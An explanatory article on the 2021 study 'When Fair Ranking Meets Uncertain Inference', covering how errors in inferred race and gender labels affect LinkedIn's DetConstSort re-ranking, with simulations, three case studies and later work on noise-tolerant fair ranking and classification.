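# Fair ranking with inferred race and gender: the 2021 study by Avijit Ghosh, Ritam Dutt and Christo Wilson

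## Why would a ranking system guess people's race or gender, and how can a wrong guess make it unfair?

Many organisations use software to rank people. A recruiter searching a professional network sees candidates sorted by a predicted score, and some lenders sort applicants in a similar way. People read these lists from the top and often stop early, so a group whose members rank slightly lower on average can get much less attention. One remedy, fair re-ranking, reorders the sorted list so that each demographic group gets a set share of the top places, usually equal to its share of the whole pool. The software therefore needs data on each person's protected attributes, which are the traits, such as race or gender, that a fairness rule or discrimination law covers.

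In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021), Avijit Ghosh (Northeastern University), Ritam Dutt (Carnegie Mellon) and Christo Wilson (Northeastern) studied what happens when a ranking's operator does not know people's race or gender and guesses them. They presented the paper at SIGIR, an information retrieval conference. Other researchers had studied noisy labels in classification and in choosing unordered sets of people, but the three knew of no such work on rankings. They ran simulations and three case studies, and advised developers not to use guessed attributes in fair ranking algorithms unless the guesses are extremely accurate.

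### Why the data is missing

In US consumer credit, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race, sex, religion, colour or national origin. The FDIC, a federal bank regulator, lists some exceptions, including tests that a lender runs on itself. Mortgage lenders, however, must collect the data. Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed (2019), in *Awareness in Practice*, traced this difference to the 1970s, when regulators feared that lenders who recorded an applicant's race would use it. The Federal Reserve Board twice considered letting other lenders collect the data voluntarily and decided against it both times, the second time in 2003. A car-loan company therefore must not discriminate by race but usually has no record of its applicants' race.

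Employers have more data on race and sex. Those with 100 or more workers must report the make-up of their workforce to the government each year, and many also ask job applicants about their race and sex. Applicants may decline to answer, though, and employers may use the answers to evaluate their hiring but not to decide whom to hire. A company that sells ranking software to an employer often sees none of this data.

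Law explains only part of the shortage of demographic data. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations who worked on or close to algorithmic fairness, most of them at technology companies. Almost all described the shortage as a serious barrier. Gender and age data were usually available, but data on race was rare outside employment, healthcare and some of finance. Company lawyers worried that measuring a disparity without a plan to fix it would give evidence to a future plaintiff. Other interviewees expected the public to distrust requests for demographic data, and when firms did ask, response rates were often poor. At LinkedIn, for example, only about 6% of US members have reported their race or ethnicity to the company, according to Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation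 of LinkedIn Talent Search*.

### Guessing the missing labels

Some organisations that lack demographic data use demographic inference, which means guessing a person's protected attributes from a name, an address or a photograph. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which US lenders and health insurers use to estimate race and ethnicity. BISG starts with census figures for the share of people with a given surname who belong to each racial group, then adjusts those shares for where the person lives. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of people with some surname are white and 40% are Black, and that a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in a particular neighbourhood. For someone with that surname who lives there, the weights become 0.6 × 1 and 0.4 × 4, which rescale to 27% white and 73% Black. That is a reasonable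 estimate, but if an algorithm accepts only one label per person, the operator has to label everyone in this group Black, and roughly one in four of those labels will be wrong.

Such errors affected a settlement with Ally Financial, a car-loan company. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Department of Justice found that Ally had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers. Nobody had recorded the borrowers' race or ethnicity, so the Bureau used BISG to decide who should receive a share of the $80 million settlement, and some white borrowers got cheques, as Bogen and colleagues recount. Lenders have also used BISG to check their own decisions for disparate impact, meaning unequal results without proof of unequal intent. They now have less reason to do so, since the Bureau removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB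 Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

It is hard to tell how widespread inference is. *Hidden or Inferred* (2024), a paper on training ranking models to be fair, describes it as a common workaround. The practitioners whom Andrus and colleagues interviewed seldom deployed it outside finance, and one who worked in hiring was "deeply opposed" to it. But LinkedIn's recruiter search, a very large hiring product, did rely on it. LinkedIn began balancing the search results by gender in 2018, and has described its gender data as inferred from first names.

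### The re-ranking rule

The algorithm that Ghosh and colleagues tested also comes from LinkedIn. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, published four re-ranking algorithms, of which the 2021 study took Deterministic Constrained Sorting, or DetConstSort. The operator sets a target share $p_g$ for each group $g$. At every rank $k$, the top $k$ places must then include at least

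$$\lfloor p_g \times k \rfloor$$

members of that group, where the brackets mean "round down". A group with a target of 40% has no guaranteed place in the top two, because 0.8 rounds down to 0. It has one in the top three and two in the top five.

DetConstSort builds the list in this way:

1. Raise $k$ one step at a time until the minimum for at least one group goes up.
2. Take the highest-scoring person not yet placed from that group and put them in the next empty place. If several groups' minimums rise together, start with the group whose next person scores highest.
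3. Move the newcomer up past anyone with a lower score. Stop on reaching someone with a higher score, or someone who cannot drop a place without breaking their own group's minimum.

Because of step 3, each person has a latest permitted place, equal to the value of $k$ at which they entered the list. Geyik and colleagues proved that the procedure never gets stuck. The target shares add up to 1, so the rounded-down minimums at rank $k$ can never add up to more than $k$, and there is always room for the next person who must go in. (A warning for anyone who runs their printed pseudocode: it numbers the places from zero but counts $k$ from one, and its swap test, taken literally, lets a person slip one place too far. The written steps and the proof do not allow this, and the example below follows them.)

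Ghosh and colleagues chose DetConstSort for two reasons. They wanted to study combinations of attributes, such as Asian women or Hispanic men, and four racial categories and two genders make eight groups. DetConstSort is also the only one of the four algorithms proven to be able to meet the minimums for any number of groups. DetGreedy, the simplest of the four, takes the best-scoring candidate whenever no minimum is about to fail. With four or more groups, it can reach a place in the ranking that two groups must both fill.

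The other reason was realism, since they describe the algorithm as one that LinkedIn had tested and deployed. LinkedIn did deploy fair re-ranking to all its recruiter customers, but Geyik and colleagues state that the deployed version was a different algorithm, DetGreedy, which was easier to implement and is safe for an attribute with up to three values. This error does little harm to the study because DetGreedy enforces the same minimums and depends on the labels in the same way.

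### Three measures of a fair list

*Skew* compares a group's share of the top $k$ places with its share of the whole pool:

$$\text{Skew}_g@k = \frac{\text{share of group } g \text{ in the top } k}{\text{share of group } g \text{ in the pool}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the group is represented proportionally, and 0.5 means that it has half its proportional share of places. Geyik and colleagues use the logarithm of this ratio, so their ideal is 0. In LinkedIn's own trial, the average skew of the worse-off gender in the top 100 went from −0.259 to −0.011 on this scale, which Behzad and colleagues translate as a rise from about 77% of the proportional share to about 99%. LinkedIn very probably used inferred gender to count those women and men, which is the problem that Ghosh and colleagues set out to study.

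Skew needs a separate calculation for each group and each cut-off. *NDKL*, short for normalised discounted Kullback–Leibler divergence, puts the whole list into one number:

$$\text{NDKL} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}\sum_g D_i(g)\,\log_2\frac{D_i(g)}{D(g)}$$

Here $n$ is the length of the list, $D_i(g)$ is the share of group $g$ in the top $i$ places and $D(g)$ is its target share. The inner sum is 0 when the two sets of shares match and grows as they differ more. The factor $1/\log_2(i+1)$ gives more weight to the top of the list, and $Z$ is the sum of those factors. A lower NDKL is better. NDKL does not show which group is underrepresented, because in an evenly split pool a shortfall of women gives the same value as an equal shortfall of men.

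Neither skew nor NDKL takes account of how people read. For that, Ghosh and colleagues assume that attention falls by a constant proportion from each place to the next:

$$\text{Attention}@k = 100 \times (1-p)^{k-1} \times p, \qquad p = 0.015$$

The person in first place gets 1.5% of all attention, each later person gets 98.5% of what the one above gets, and attention halves about every 46 places. By place 300, where the lists in the simulations end, it is close to nothing. The *attention bias ratio* (ABR) takes the average attention $\eta_g$ per member of each group and divides the lowest average by the highest:

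$$\text{ABR} = \frac{\min_g \eta_g}{\max_g \eta_g}$$

An ABR of 1 means that every group gets equal attention per person. DetConstSort directly adjusts how groups are represented, which is what skew and NDKL measure. Its rule doesn't use attention, so ABR is the more independent check.

### Ten candidates and two wrong labels

A small example shows how a wrong label can make a ranking unfair. Ten candidates score from 10 down to 1, in the order A1, B1, A2, A3, B2, A4, B3, A5, A6, B4. The letter gives each candidate's true group. Group A makes up 60% of the pool and group B 40%, and the ranking's targets are the same percentages. Suppose an inference tool labels B2 (score 6) as A and A4 (score 5) as B. The table shows which candidate DetConstSort adds at each step.

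| $k$ | Minimum for A | Minimum for B | Added with true labels | Added with the two wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | nobody | nobody |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | A1 | A1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | B1 | B1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | A2 | A2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | A3, B2 | A3, A4 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | nobody | nobody |
| 7 | 4 | 2 | A4 | B2 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | B3 | B3 |
| 9 | 5 | 3 | A5 | A5 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | A6, B4 | A6, B4 |

With the true labels, the original order is already fair, so the algorithm doesn't change it. The top five are A1, B1, A2, A3 and B2. Group B has two of the five places, or 40%, so its skew is 1.

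With the wrong labels, everything runs as before until $k = 5$, when the minimum for B rises to two. The next person labelled B is A4, who goes into fifth place. B2 enters only at $k = 7$, as the fourth person labelled A, and lands in sixth place. B2 has a higher score than A4 and would normally move ahead, but A4 entered at $k = 5$ and may not drop below fifth place, because the top five would then include too few people labelled B. The top five are therefore A1, B1, A2, A3 and A4. Group B actually has one place out of five, so its skew is 0.5. B2 has lost a place to someone with a lower score because of a rule meant to protect group B.

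If the tool counts a minority member as majority, that person loses the protection of the minimum and has to compete among the majority. The tool can also count a majority member as minority, which gives that person one of the protected places, and the algorithm then prevents anyone ranked lower from displacing them.

In this example, group B loses a place in the top five only when both labels are wrong. If only B2 had the wrong label and the targets stayed the same, B3 would take fifth place. Group B would keep its two places, but B2 would still lose out to someone with a lower score. If only A4 had the wrong label, the top five would not change, but B3 would drop from seventh place to eighth, behind the lower-scoring A5. An overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the harm, which depends on who gets the wrong label, in which direction, and how close they are to a rank where a group's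 required minimum goes up.

DetGreedy offers no escape. Run on the same ten people with the same two wrong labels, it returns the same top five.

The summary measures barely change, with NDKL going from 0.177 to 0.188 and ABR from 0.988 to 0.981. Even the fair list does not reach an NDKL of 0, because the person in first place must belong to one group or the other, and that single place accounts for about nine-tenths of the total. ABR hardly moves because, on this attention curve, the tenth person still gets 87% of the attention the first gets. Both measures suit lists of hundreds better than lists of ten. On a short list, the loss is visible in the skew at the cut-off instead.

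Even skew reveals the damage only when it is calculated with the true labels. Ghosh and colleagues could measure the damage because they gave the algorithm wrong labels and then scored its output against reference labels they had kept back. An employer or lender that infers demographics because it has no other data lacks those reference labels. Its records would count both B1 and A4 as members of B in the top five, so it would calculate a skew of exactly 1.

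## What did the experiments test, and what did they find?

Ghosh and colleagues first measured the errors of five existing inference tools, because the harm from a wrong label depends on who is mislabeled and as what. They then ran the fair-ranking algorithm DetConstSort on simulated people, whose labels they corrupted by a controlled amount, and on three real rankings, one each of chess players, startup founders and equestrians.

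### The five tools and their errors

Three of the tools infer race or ethnicity from a name. EthCNN is a neural network that processes a name as a string of characters, and Ethnicolr, a public software library, works in a similar way. NamePrism was trained on email contact lists. People tend to write to others of similar age, language and location, so names that appear in the same list often belong to the same group. Genderize infers gender from a first name, using about 115 million names from 242 countries and territories, but its operators do not reveal where they got the names. DeepFace, the only one of the five tools that uses photographs, infers both race and gender. The possible labels were Asian, Black, Hispanic or white for race, and man or woman for gender.

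The researchers checked the four name-based tools against North Carolina's public voter records, which include each voter's name, race and gender. They checked DeepFace against FairFace, a public collection of labelled face photographs. The tools tended to label members of minorities as white, and DeepFace also tended to label women as men. Both errors leave people out of groups that the re-ranking is meant to protect.

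Later tests found the same bias. In *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), Pipal, Wack and Vogel ran several tools on about 18,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of white, Black and Hispanic voters and somewhat fewer Asian voters. Ethnicolr labelled 67.9% of them correctly. A tool that used only surnames labelled 82% of the Black voters white. Newer methods do somewhat better. The best tool that labelled everybody got 78.5% right. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, got 89.3% right among the voters it labelled, but it declined to label half of the sample, including three-quarters of the Black voters.

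Gender seems much easier to infer overall, but the errors are unevenly distributed. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, compared Genderize's guesses with the self-reported gender of 19,924 social scientists. The tool was wrong for only 4.6% of them, but it misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men, and it was wrong for 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men. On a set of Chinese names that Pipal and colleagues had deliberately filled with ambiguous cases, Genderize picked the more common gender for 70.4% of the names it could label. Errors in inferring ethnicity can also vary by gender. *Equal accuracy for Andrew and Abubakar*, which tested name-ethnicity tools, found that NamePrism recognised 79% of men with Arabic names and 63% of women with Arabic names. These errors matter for a study that ranks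 groups such as Asian women, because both race and gender must be guessed correctly to put a person in the right group.

Ghosh and colleagues probably underestimated DeepFace's errors when they tested it on FairFace. The developer of the DeepFace software library explains in *Race and Ethnicity Prediction in Keras* that its race model was trained on FairFace's training images, and reports 68% accuracy on images held back from training. Ghosh and colleagues do not state which part of FairFace they used, so their test may have included images the model had already seen in training.

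### Simulated rankings

For the simulations, the researchers chose six sets of target shares, A to F. For each set, they created 1,000 people per group, gave everyone a random score between 0 and 1, and sorted them by score. DetConstSort then built a list of 300 meant to match the targets. They ran this 100 times at each level of label accuracy, from 0.1 to 1.0, and averaged the results. The table shows the targets and the scores of the blind ranking, which sorts people by score and ignores group.

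| Set | Target shares | Blind NDKL | Blind ABR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | White 33%, Black 33%, Asian 33% | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| B | White 20%, Black 30%, Asian 50% | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| C | White 10%, Black 30%, Asian 60% | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| D | White 10%, Black 20%, Asian 70% | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| E | White 25%, Black 25%, Asian 25%, Hispanic 25% | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| F | White 10%, Black 20%, Asian 60%, Hispanic 10% | 0.42 | 0.70 |

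The simulations' odd set-up affects most of the results. Scores were unrelated to group, and every group had 1,000 members regardless of its target, so the blind ranking gave each group roughly the same number of places. That is already fair for A and E, and their small NDKL values come from chance near the top of the list. The blind ranking looks bad for D only because the target is 70% Asian while the pool is one-third Asian. In a hiring search, the target is usually the make-up of the pool, and the unfairness comes from some groups tending to get lower scores, which did not happen in the simulations.

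As the labels got worse, so did both fairness measures: NDKL rose and ABR fell. For representation, the size of the effect follows from the design, although the paper does not work it out. Suppose that a fraction $a$ of the labels is correct, and that the errors fall evenly on the other $m-1$ groups. A group with target share $p_g$ will then on average fill this share of the re-ranked list:

$$a\,p_g + \frac{(1-a)(1-p_g)}{m-1}$$

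The first term counts members who take one of their own group's places, and the second counts members who take a place meant for another group because of a wrong label. For set D the formula gives these shares:

| Label accuracy | White (target 10%) | Black (target 20%) | Asian (target 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| 90% | 13.5% | 22% | 64.5% |
| 70% | 20.5% | 26% | 53.5% |
| 50% | 27.5% | 30% | 42.5% |
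| 33% (random guessing) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10% | 41.5% | 38% | 20.5% |

At 70% accuracy, which is about Ethnicolr's accuracy on voters, the smallest group already has twice its target share. Random labels give the same result as the blind ranking, and labels worse than random move the list away from the target.

The formula also explains much of the second finding, that the damage depended on the mix of groups. For A and B, NDKL stayed low at every level of accuracy, because their targets are equal or nearly so and even random labels give about the right mix. Their ABR did get worse when accuracy was low. For C and D, where one group dominates, Ghosh and colleagues found the reverse. They write that these sets had "low NDKL scores", which would be a good result, but the contrast they draw only makes sense if the scores were high. They then name E as the worst case and describe it as having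 a clear majority and three much smaller minorities, but E has four equal groups. The description fits F, and two paragraphs later they list E among the more uniform sets, so naming E here is almost certainly a mistake.

The third finding, and the one most likely to worry a developer, is that in some cases the blind ranking was fairer than the ranking meant to be fair. For representation, though, the formula suggests that this should happen only when the labels are worse than random guesses, and nobody would deploy a tool that inaccurate.

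The ABR comparison has a different weakness. ABR does not depend on the target, and the researchers made the three-group pools for A to D in the same way, so the blind rankings should have had about the same ABR. The published values range from 0.66 to 0.91. Single random lists could differ that much, but averages of 100 lists should not. With a blind baseline as high as 0.91, a re-ranked list can easily look worse.

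Two further measures track the side effects of re-ranking. *NDCG* (normalised discounted cumulative gain) shows how well a list keeps high scorers near the top, and the blind rankings all score 1.0. *MARC* (maximum absolute rank change) is the average number of places moved by members of the group that moves most. NDCG hardly dropped after re-ranking, though it dropped more for D and F than for A and E. The design made a small drop likely, because every group had plenty of high scorers. Even in set D, where DetConstSort must fill 210 places from one group of 1,000, it only has to go down to a score of about 0.79. MARC fell as the labels became more accurate, though less clearly for the sets with a dominant group.

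### Three real rankings

The case studies use real-world lists in which scores and demographic groups are related. In January 2021 the researchers downloaded the official ratings of the world chess and equestrian federations, and a list from the business database Crunchbase of US founders who had received Series A funding (an early round of investment) in the previous five years. They ranked the founders by the amount raised. All three sources included names, photographs and self-identified gender.

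None of the lists gave people's race, so the researchers paid crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge it from photographs. Three workers judged each picture, and the researchers used the majority answer as the person's perceived race. They dropped people without a picture, people whose race had no majority answer (6% of chess players, 4% of founders and 2% of equestrians), and any combination of race and gender that made up less than 1% of a list. That left 3,251 chess players, 3,308 founders and 1,115 equestrians.

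The researchers compared six versions of each list. The baseline was the original order, and the oracle was DetConstSort's re-ranking with self-identified gender and perceived race. Three more re-rankings used Genderize for gender, with EthCNN, Ethnicolr or NamePrism for race, and the last used DeepFace for both. The researchers scored every list against the reference labels used for the oracle.

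In the original chess ranking, white and Asian men were over-represented near the top, and white men got a disproportionate share of attention. The oracle brought every group's skew close to 1, mostly by moving white women up a long way. All four re-rankings with inferred labels were much less fair than the oracle, and the one that used EthCNN was less fair than the original ranking. This result matters more than its counterpart in the simulations, because the errors came from a tool that somebody might use.

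Hispanic men, for example, ended up with less representation than in the original list because EthCNN labelled 15 white men and two Asian men as Hispanic men, and labelled three Hispanic men as white men.

Women lost out in a similar way. EthCNN and Genderize together labeled five Asian men as Asian women and three as white women. These men had high scores, so in the re-ranking they filled places that should have gone to women from further down the list. Asian men kept their advantage, and women received less attention than in either the oracle ranking or the original one. Such mistakes are unsurprising in an international list, given the errors that Lockhart and colleagues found for Chinese names.

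Re-ranking with the wrong labels also moved people shorter distances than re-ranking with the oracle, the opposite of the pattern in the simulations. A fair ranking of the chess players requires large moves, and the inferred labels failed to identify many of the people who should have been moved. NDCG barely changed in any version, so an operator who monitored only ranking quality would not have noticed the problem.

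The list of founders was the fairest before re-ranking. Asian women were over-represented and Hispanic men under-represented, but the other groups were close to their proper share. Re-ranking with the reference labels evened out the skew, although Black and Hispanic men still got somewhat less attention than others.

With inferred labels, Hispanic men stayed under-represented. The five people the tools labelled as Hispanic men were all white or Asian, so the protected places did not help actual Hispanic men. Under NamePrism, Black men ended up over-represented. The tool labelled three high-scoring Black men as white or Asian, and they kept their high places on their scores alone. DetConstSort still had to meet the minimum for Black men, so it moved two low-scoring Black men to very high ranks, pushing other people down.

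EthCNN and Ethnicolr both misclassified some Asian women as white women or Asian men. As a result, the skew of Asian women rose, but the attention they received fell. A group can therefore have more than its share of places but be low in the ranking, which is a good reason to report both measures.

The original ranking of equestrians was again far from fair, but the inferred labels worked reasonably well on average. NDKL and ABR were closer to the oracle than to the baseline. Ghosh and colleagues do not explain why the inference tools helped here but failed in chess.

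Although the average improved, Asian men benefited little. They had low skew and little attention in the original list. The oracle corrected this, but most of the inferred re-rankings did not, because the tools kept confusing Asian men with white men. The exception was NamePrism, which recognised six out of seven Asian men. In some cases the tools also labelled white women as Asian men. DetConstSort then moved those women up sharply, and white women became over-represented.

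### How much the case studies can bear

The counts in these case studies are small and probably describe the top 300, the cut-off that the researchers set for their experiments. They cannot refer to the full lists, because the 1% rule means that the equestrian data must contain at least 11 Asian men, and the NamePrism result concerns only seven. A group that makes up 2% of the pool should get six of the top 300 places, so three wrong labels can halve its representation. Each case study also uses a single list, with no repeated draws to show how much the results would vary with other people in it. The chess case shows that harm to Hispanic men is a real possibility with real names, but three case studies are too few to estimate how common such harm is.

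It is also unclear how the wrong labels got into the lists. The researchers write that they deliberately misclassified data using the measured error rates, which would make each particular mistake a matter of chance. But they also say they chose lists with names and photographs because the tools needed them, and they discuss the mistakes as the tools' own. It is more natural to conclude that the tools produced the wrong labels. If the researchers instead introduced the mistakes at random, different players would lose places in the chess list on another run. It is also unclear whether the targets in the case studies came from the reference labels or the inferred ones. An operator without demographic data would have only the inferred labels.

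The paper's most striking claim is that re-ranking harmed groups that had been treated fairly before. In their discussion, Ghosh and colleagues give Hispanic men among the equestrians as the example, but they do not mention this group in their results. There they report that Hispanic men in chess fell below their original representation, without saying that the original was fair. Women in chess, who got less attention than before, are a clearer case of re-ranking hurting the people it should have helped, but the baseline had not treated them fairly.

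The reference labels are open to question too. Perceived race is a sensible standard when the concern is that a recruiter will discriminate on sight. It is less suitable for judging tools trained on self-reported race, because a tool that correctly infers how someone identifies is marked wrong if the crowd workers perceived that person differently. It may also favour DeepFace, which worked from photographs, as the crowd workers did. The researchers acknowledge that four racial categories and two genders leave many people out. Lockhart and colleagues point out that a tool limited to two genders is wrong about every non-binary person. The experiments could not count those errors because the source lists also offered only two genders.

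Finally, error rates from North Carolina may not apply to chess players and riders from around the world. *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, a comparison that includes Genderize, found that tests on Western populations substantially underestimate errors in multicultural data. The evidence for race is mixed. When Pipal and colleagues moved from voters to an international sample of political scientists, the accuracy of rethnicity, another tool trained on US voters, fell from 73.7% to 55.8%, while Ethnicolr's rose from 67.9% to 74.6%. The second sample used perceived race and had a different mix of groups, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a developer could not have predicted from the voter test which tool would do better on the new sample.

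## Can a ranking be made fair when the labels are uncertain?

A noise-tolerant algorithm allows for errors in the labels instead of treating every guess as fact. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson doubted this remedy in 2021, partly because it can guarantee fairness only on average over many lists, not in any particular list. They thought that might be acceptable for online dating but not for a recruiter's résumé search. They also doubted that an operator could put a firm limit on an inference tool's error rates. Even if the operator measured the rate for every group, the algorithm would have to allow for the highest one, so the number of rankings needed for the average to become fair would depend on the group with the least certain labels.

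### Counting probabilities instead of labels

*Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2022) presents an algorithm that partly addresses the first doubt. It uses each person's probability of belonging to each group. Given ten people like the one in the BISG example, each with a 73% chance of being Black, it counts 7.3 Black candidates, whereas an ordinary re-ranking algorithm would count ten.

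Let $P_{ig}$ be the probability that person $i$ belongs to group $g$, and $U_{kg}$ the largest number of members of $g$ that the operator wants in the top $k$. The algorithm looks for the best-scoring list that satisfies, at every rank $k$,

$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} P_{ig} \;\le\; U_{kg}\,(1 + t_k)$$

where $t_k$ is a tolerance that shrinks further down the list. The rule sets maximums where DetConstSort sets minimums, but with two groups a maximum for one is a minimum for the other. Finding the best list exactly is computationally intractable. The algorithm therefore first lets people occupy fractions of places, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program, and then rounds the answer to a real list with some randomness.

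The method assumes that the probabilities are correct and that one person's group gives no information about another's. The second assumption matters because independent errors partly cancel out.

Errors in the labels cancel poorly near the top of a ranking. Take two people who each have a 50% chance of being a woman. Half the time both have the same gender, so no algorithm can guarantee one woman and one man in the top two. Among $k$ such people, the number of women typically differs from $k/2$ by about $\sqrt{k}/2$, which is a fraction $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the target: 20% in the top 25 and 10% in the top 100. Mehrotra and Vishnoi proved that their list very probably stays within a tolerance that shrinks at roughly this rate, at every rank at once, and that no algorithm can do much better in general. Their second proof implies that, for two groups with equal targets and labels that are uncertain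 enough, no algorithm can guarantee with 95% confidence that the excess stays below the following figures.

| Places | Maximum per group | Smallest excess an algorithm can promise |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 | 12.5 | 25%, or about 3 people |
| Top 100 | 50 | 13%, or about 6 people |
| Top 400 | 200 | 6%, or about 13 people |

The guarantee applies to a single list. Errors average out across the people in it, so the operator doesn't need many rankings. This largely removes the first doubt for long lists, but not for the top 10 or 25 places, where a recruiter looks first.

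The positive guarantee is also weaker than its $1/\sqrt{k}$ rate suggests, because its constants are large. For two equal groups and a 5% chance of failure, the main formula allows an excess of more than 100% on lists with fewer than about 70,000 places, so it rules nothing out for them. In their experiments, Mehrotra and Vishnoi used a far smaller tolerance, chosen as a rule of thumb. The evidence for the algorithm on short lists is therefore experimental.

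On the second doubt, the tolerance in the formula depends on the group with the smallest permitted number of places, even if another group's labels are less certain. But an operator who cannot measure a tool's error rates will not have correct probabilities either, so the practical difficulty remains.

### Synthetic people, then chess players

Mehrotra and Vishnoi first tested the algorithm on synthetic data with two groups, filling 25 places from 500 people and averaging over 500 runs. The labels were wrong for 40% of the people labelled minority and 10% of those labelled majority (the false discovery rates). The goal was equal representation. On the fairness measure, 1 means equal numbers of both groups at every fifth place, and 0 means a list drawn entirely from one group.

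The list scored about 0.75 with no intervention. Three ordinary fair algorithms, including LinkedIn's DetGreedy, scored at most 0.68 under tight constraints, lower than with no intervention. The noise-tolerant algorithm scored about 0.81 and kept at least 98% of the ranking quality. The tight constraints were realistic because they include every setting strict enough to guarantee the 80% rule, a US rule of thumb that no group's selection rate should fall below four-fifths of the highest.

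An ordinary algorithm gives half the places to people labelled minority. Since 60% of them and 10% of everyone else really are minority, the real minority share is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 35%. To reach 50%, people labelled minority must get 80% of the places, since 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The noise-tolerant algorithm uses the probabilities to make this correction. Adding the chance variation of a 25-place list gives scores of about 0.68 and 0.81, the same as in the experiment. The noise-tolerant algorithm seems to have removed the systematic error, and most of the remaining unfairness is due to chance.

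Real inference tools seldom give correct probabilities, so the next test used image search results for various occupations and took the probabilities from a gender classifier. These were badly off. Of the images given a 25% to 50% chance of showing a man, more than 75% showed one. The noise-tolerant algorithm still scored highest, at about 0.81, while the ordinary fair algorithms scored at most 0.77.

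The third test bears most directly on the 2021 study because it used the same chess data. Mehrotra and Vishnoi inferred race and gender from names and aimed for equal numbers of white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women. The probabilities were again inaccurate. Only 31% of the players given a more than 75% chance of being non-white men actually were. Every fair algorithm still did better than no intervention, with the noise-tolerant one scoring about 0.67 and the ordinary ones about 0.61.

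In the 2021 study, by contrast, one of the four re-rankings with inferred labels left the chess list less fair than before. The two results are compatible because the tests differed. The 2021 study aimed for proportional representation, while the other test aimed for equal representation. Since 82% of the players are white, equal representation is much further from the original order, and even an inaccurate correction moves the list towards it. The other test also merged Asian, Black and Hispanic players into one group, so confusing them with one another did no harm. It used a different fairness measure and ran the names through Ethnicolr, whereas the re-ranking that backfired in 2021 used EthCNN. The chess data therefore shows that, with a particular tool and goal, fair ranking with inferred labels can be worse than leaving a list alone, but not that it generally is.

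### Re-ranking compared with fair training

An operator can use fair learning-to-rank, which penalises unfair rankings while training the scoring model, instead of re-ranking a finished list. Olulana, Cachel and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Hidden or Inferred*, using seven strategies. They trained the models on data that either included people's true sex or omitted sex, then ranked new people whose sex the system had to infer or ignore.

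| Strategy | Sex in training | Sex when scoring new people | Labels for DetConstSort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Not used | Not used | No re-ranking |
| LTR | True | Inferred | No re-ranking |
| Hidden | True | Same value for everyone | No re-ranking |
| FairLTR | True, with a fairness penalty | Inferred | No re-ranking |
| Oblivious + re-ranking | Not used | Not used | Inferred |
| LTR + re-ranking | True | Inferred | Inferred |
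| Hidden + re-ranking | True | Same value for everyone | Inferred |

The data covered law students, professional basketball players, criminal defendants and Boston Marathon finishers. The researchers flipped between 0% and 100% of the sex labels in each group, in ten-point steps, and measured how much exposure the disadvantaged group got relative to the other.

FairLTR became less fair as errors increased on three of the four datasets. The model had learned to raise the scores of the disadvantaged group, and members who got the wrong label lost that bonus. On the marathon dataset, the model kept a small penalty for women, so wrong labels helped them. Errors affected re-ranking less, and the researchers recommend it over fair training when labels are poor. They also conclude that inferring sex is better than ignoring it while errors stay below about 10%, although their detailed results put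 the limit at 15% to 20%. They still want inference to be heavily monitored by operators, "if not discouraged".

When one group is small, a 10% error rate can mean that far more than 10% of the people labelled as members of that group are mislabelled. Women made up 22% of the basketball players. If 10% of each gender are mislabelled, 28% of the people labelled women are men. If 20% are mislabelled, that share rises to 47%, which is higher than the false discovery rate at which ordinary algorithms failed in Mehrotra and Vishnoi's synthetic test.

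Re-ranking is robust to label errors partly because the researchers set each group's target share from the inferred labels. If every label is wrong in a basketball list that is 78% men, DetConstSort reserves 78% of the places for people labeled as women. Those people are the men, who would have been allotted 78% of the places with correct labels. Everyone's score is unchanged, so the ranking is the same as with perfect labels. The worst case is therefore near 50% errors, where the labels carry no information. If the operator had set the targets from true population figures, swapping the labels would have given men the women's 22% share. Errors scattered among three or more groups don't restore the original ranking either.

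The researchers also tried three commercial name services, whose results depended heavily on the names they could not classify. Namsor labelled 397 basketball players correctly but gave no answer for the other 595. The researchers put these players in the disadvantaged group to avoid withholding help from any woman. Since 464 of them were men, this raised the error rate from zero to 47%.

### Fair classifiers with bad labels or none

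Two of the 2021 researchers later tested whether noise-tolerant methods work better in classification, where a model makes a yes-or-no prediction about each person. In *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) compared 14 classifiers. Two had no fairness rule, seven were ordinary fair classifiers, three were noise-tolerant, and two were designed to be fair without demographic data. The classifiers predicted public health insurance coverage, employment, law school admission and hospital readmission among diabetes patients. The researchers flipped people's recorded sex with a probability between 10% and 90%, then used the true labels to check whether men and women had similar rates of correct and incorrect positive predictions.

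Only one of the three noise-tolerant classifiers, Private Learning, did consistently well. The other two had poor accuracy, with or without added noise. Two ordinary methods, sample reweighting and exponentiated gradient reduction, also did consistently well. Sample reweighting gives more weight to under-represented combinations of group and outcome in the training data. Exponentiated gradient reduction repeatedly retrains a classifier while increasing the penalty for unfair errors. Adversarially reweighted learning did well without any data on sex, though it fell short on fairness in the employment task. It trains a second model to find the kinds of people the classifier misclassifies, then gives those people more weight.

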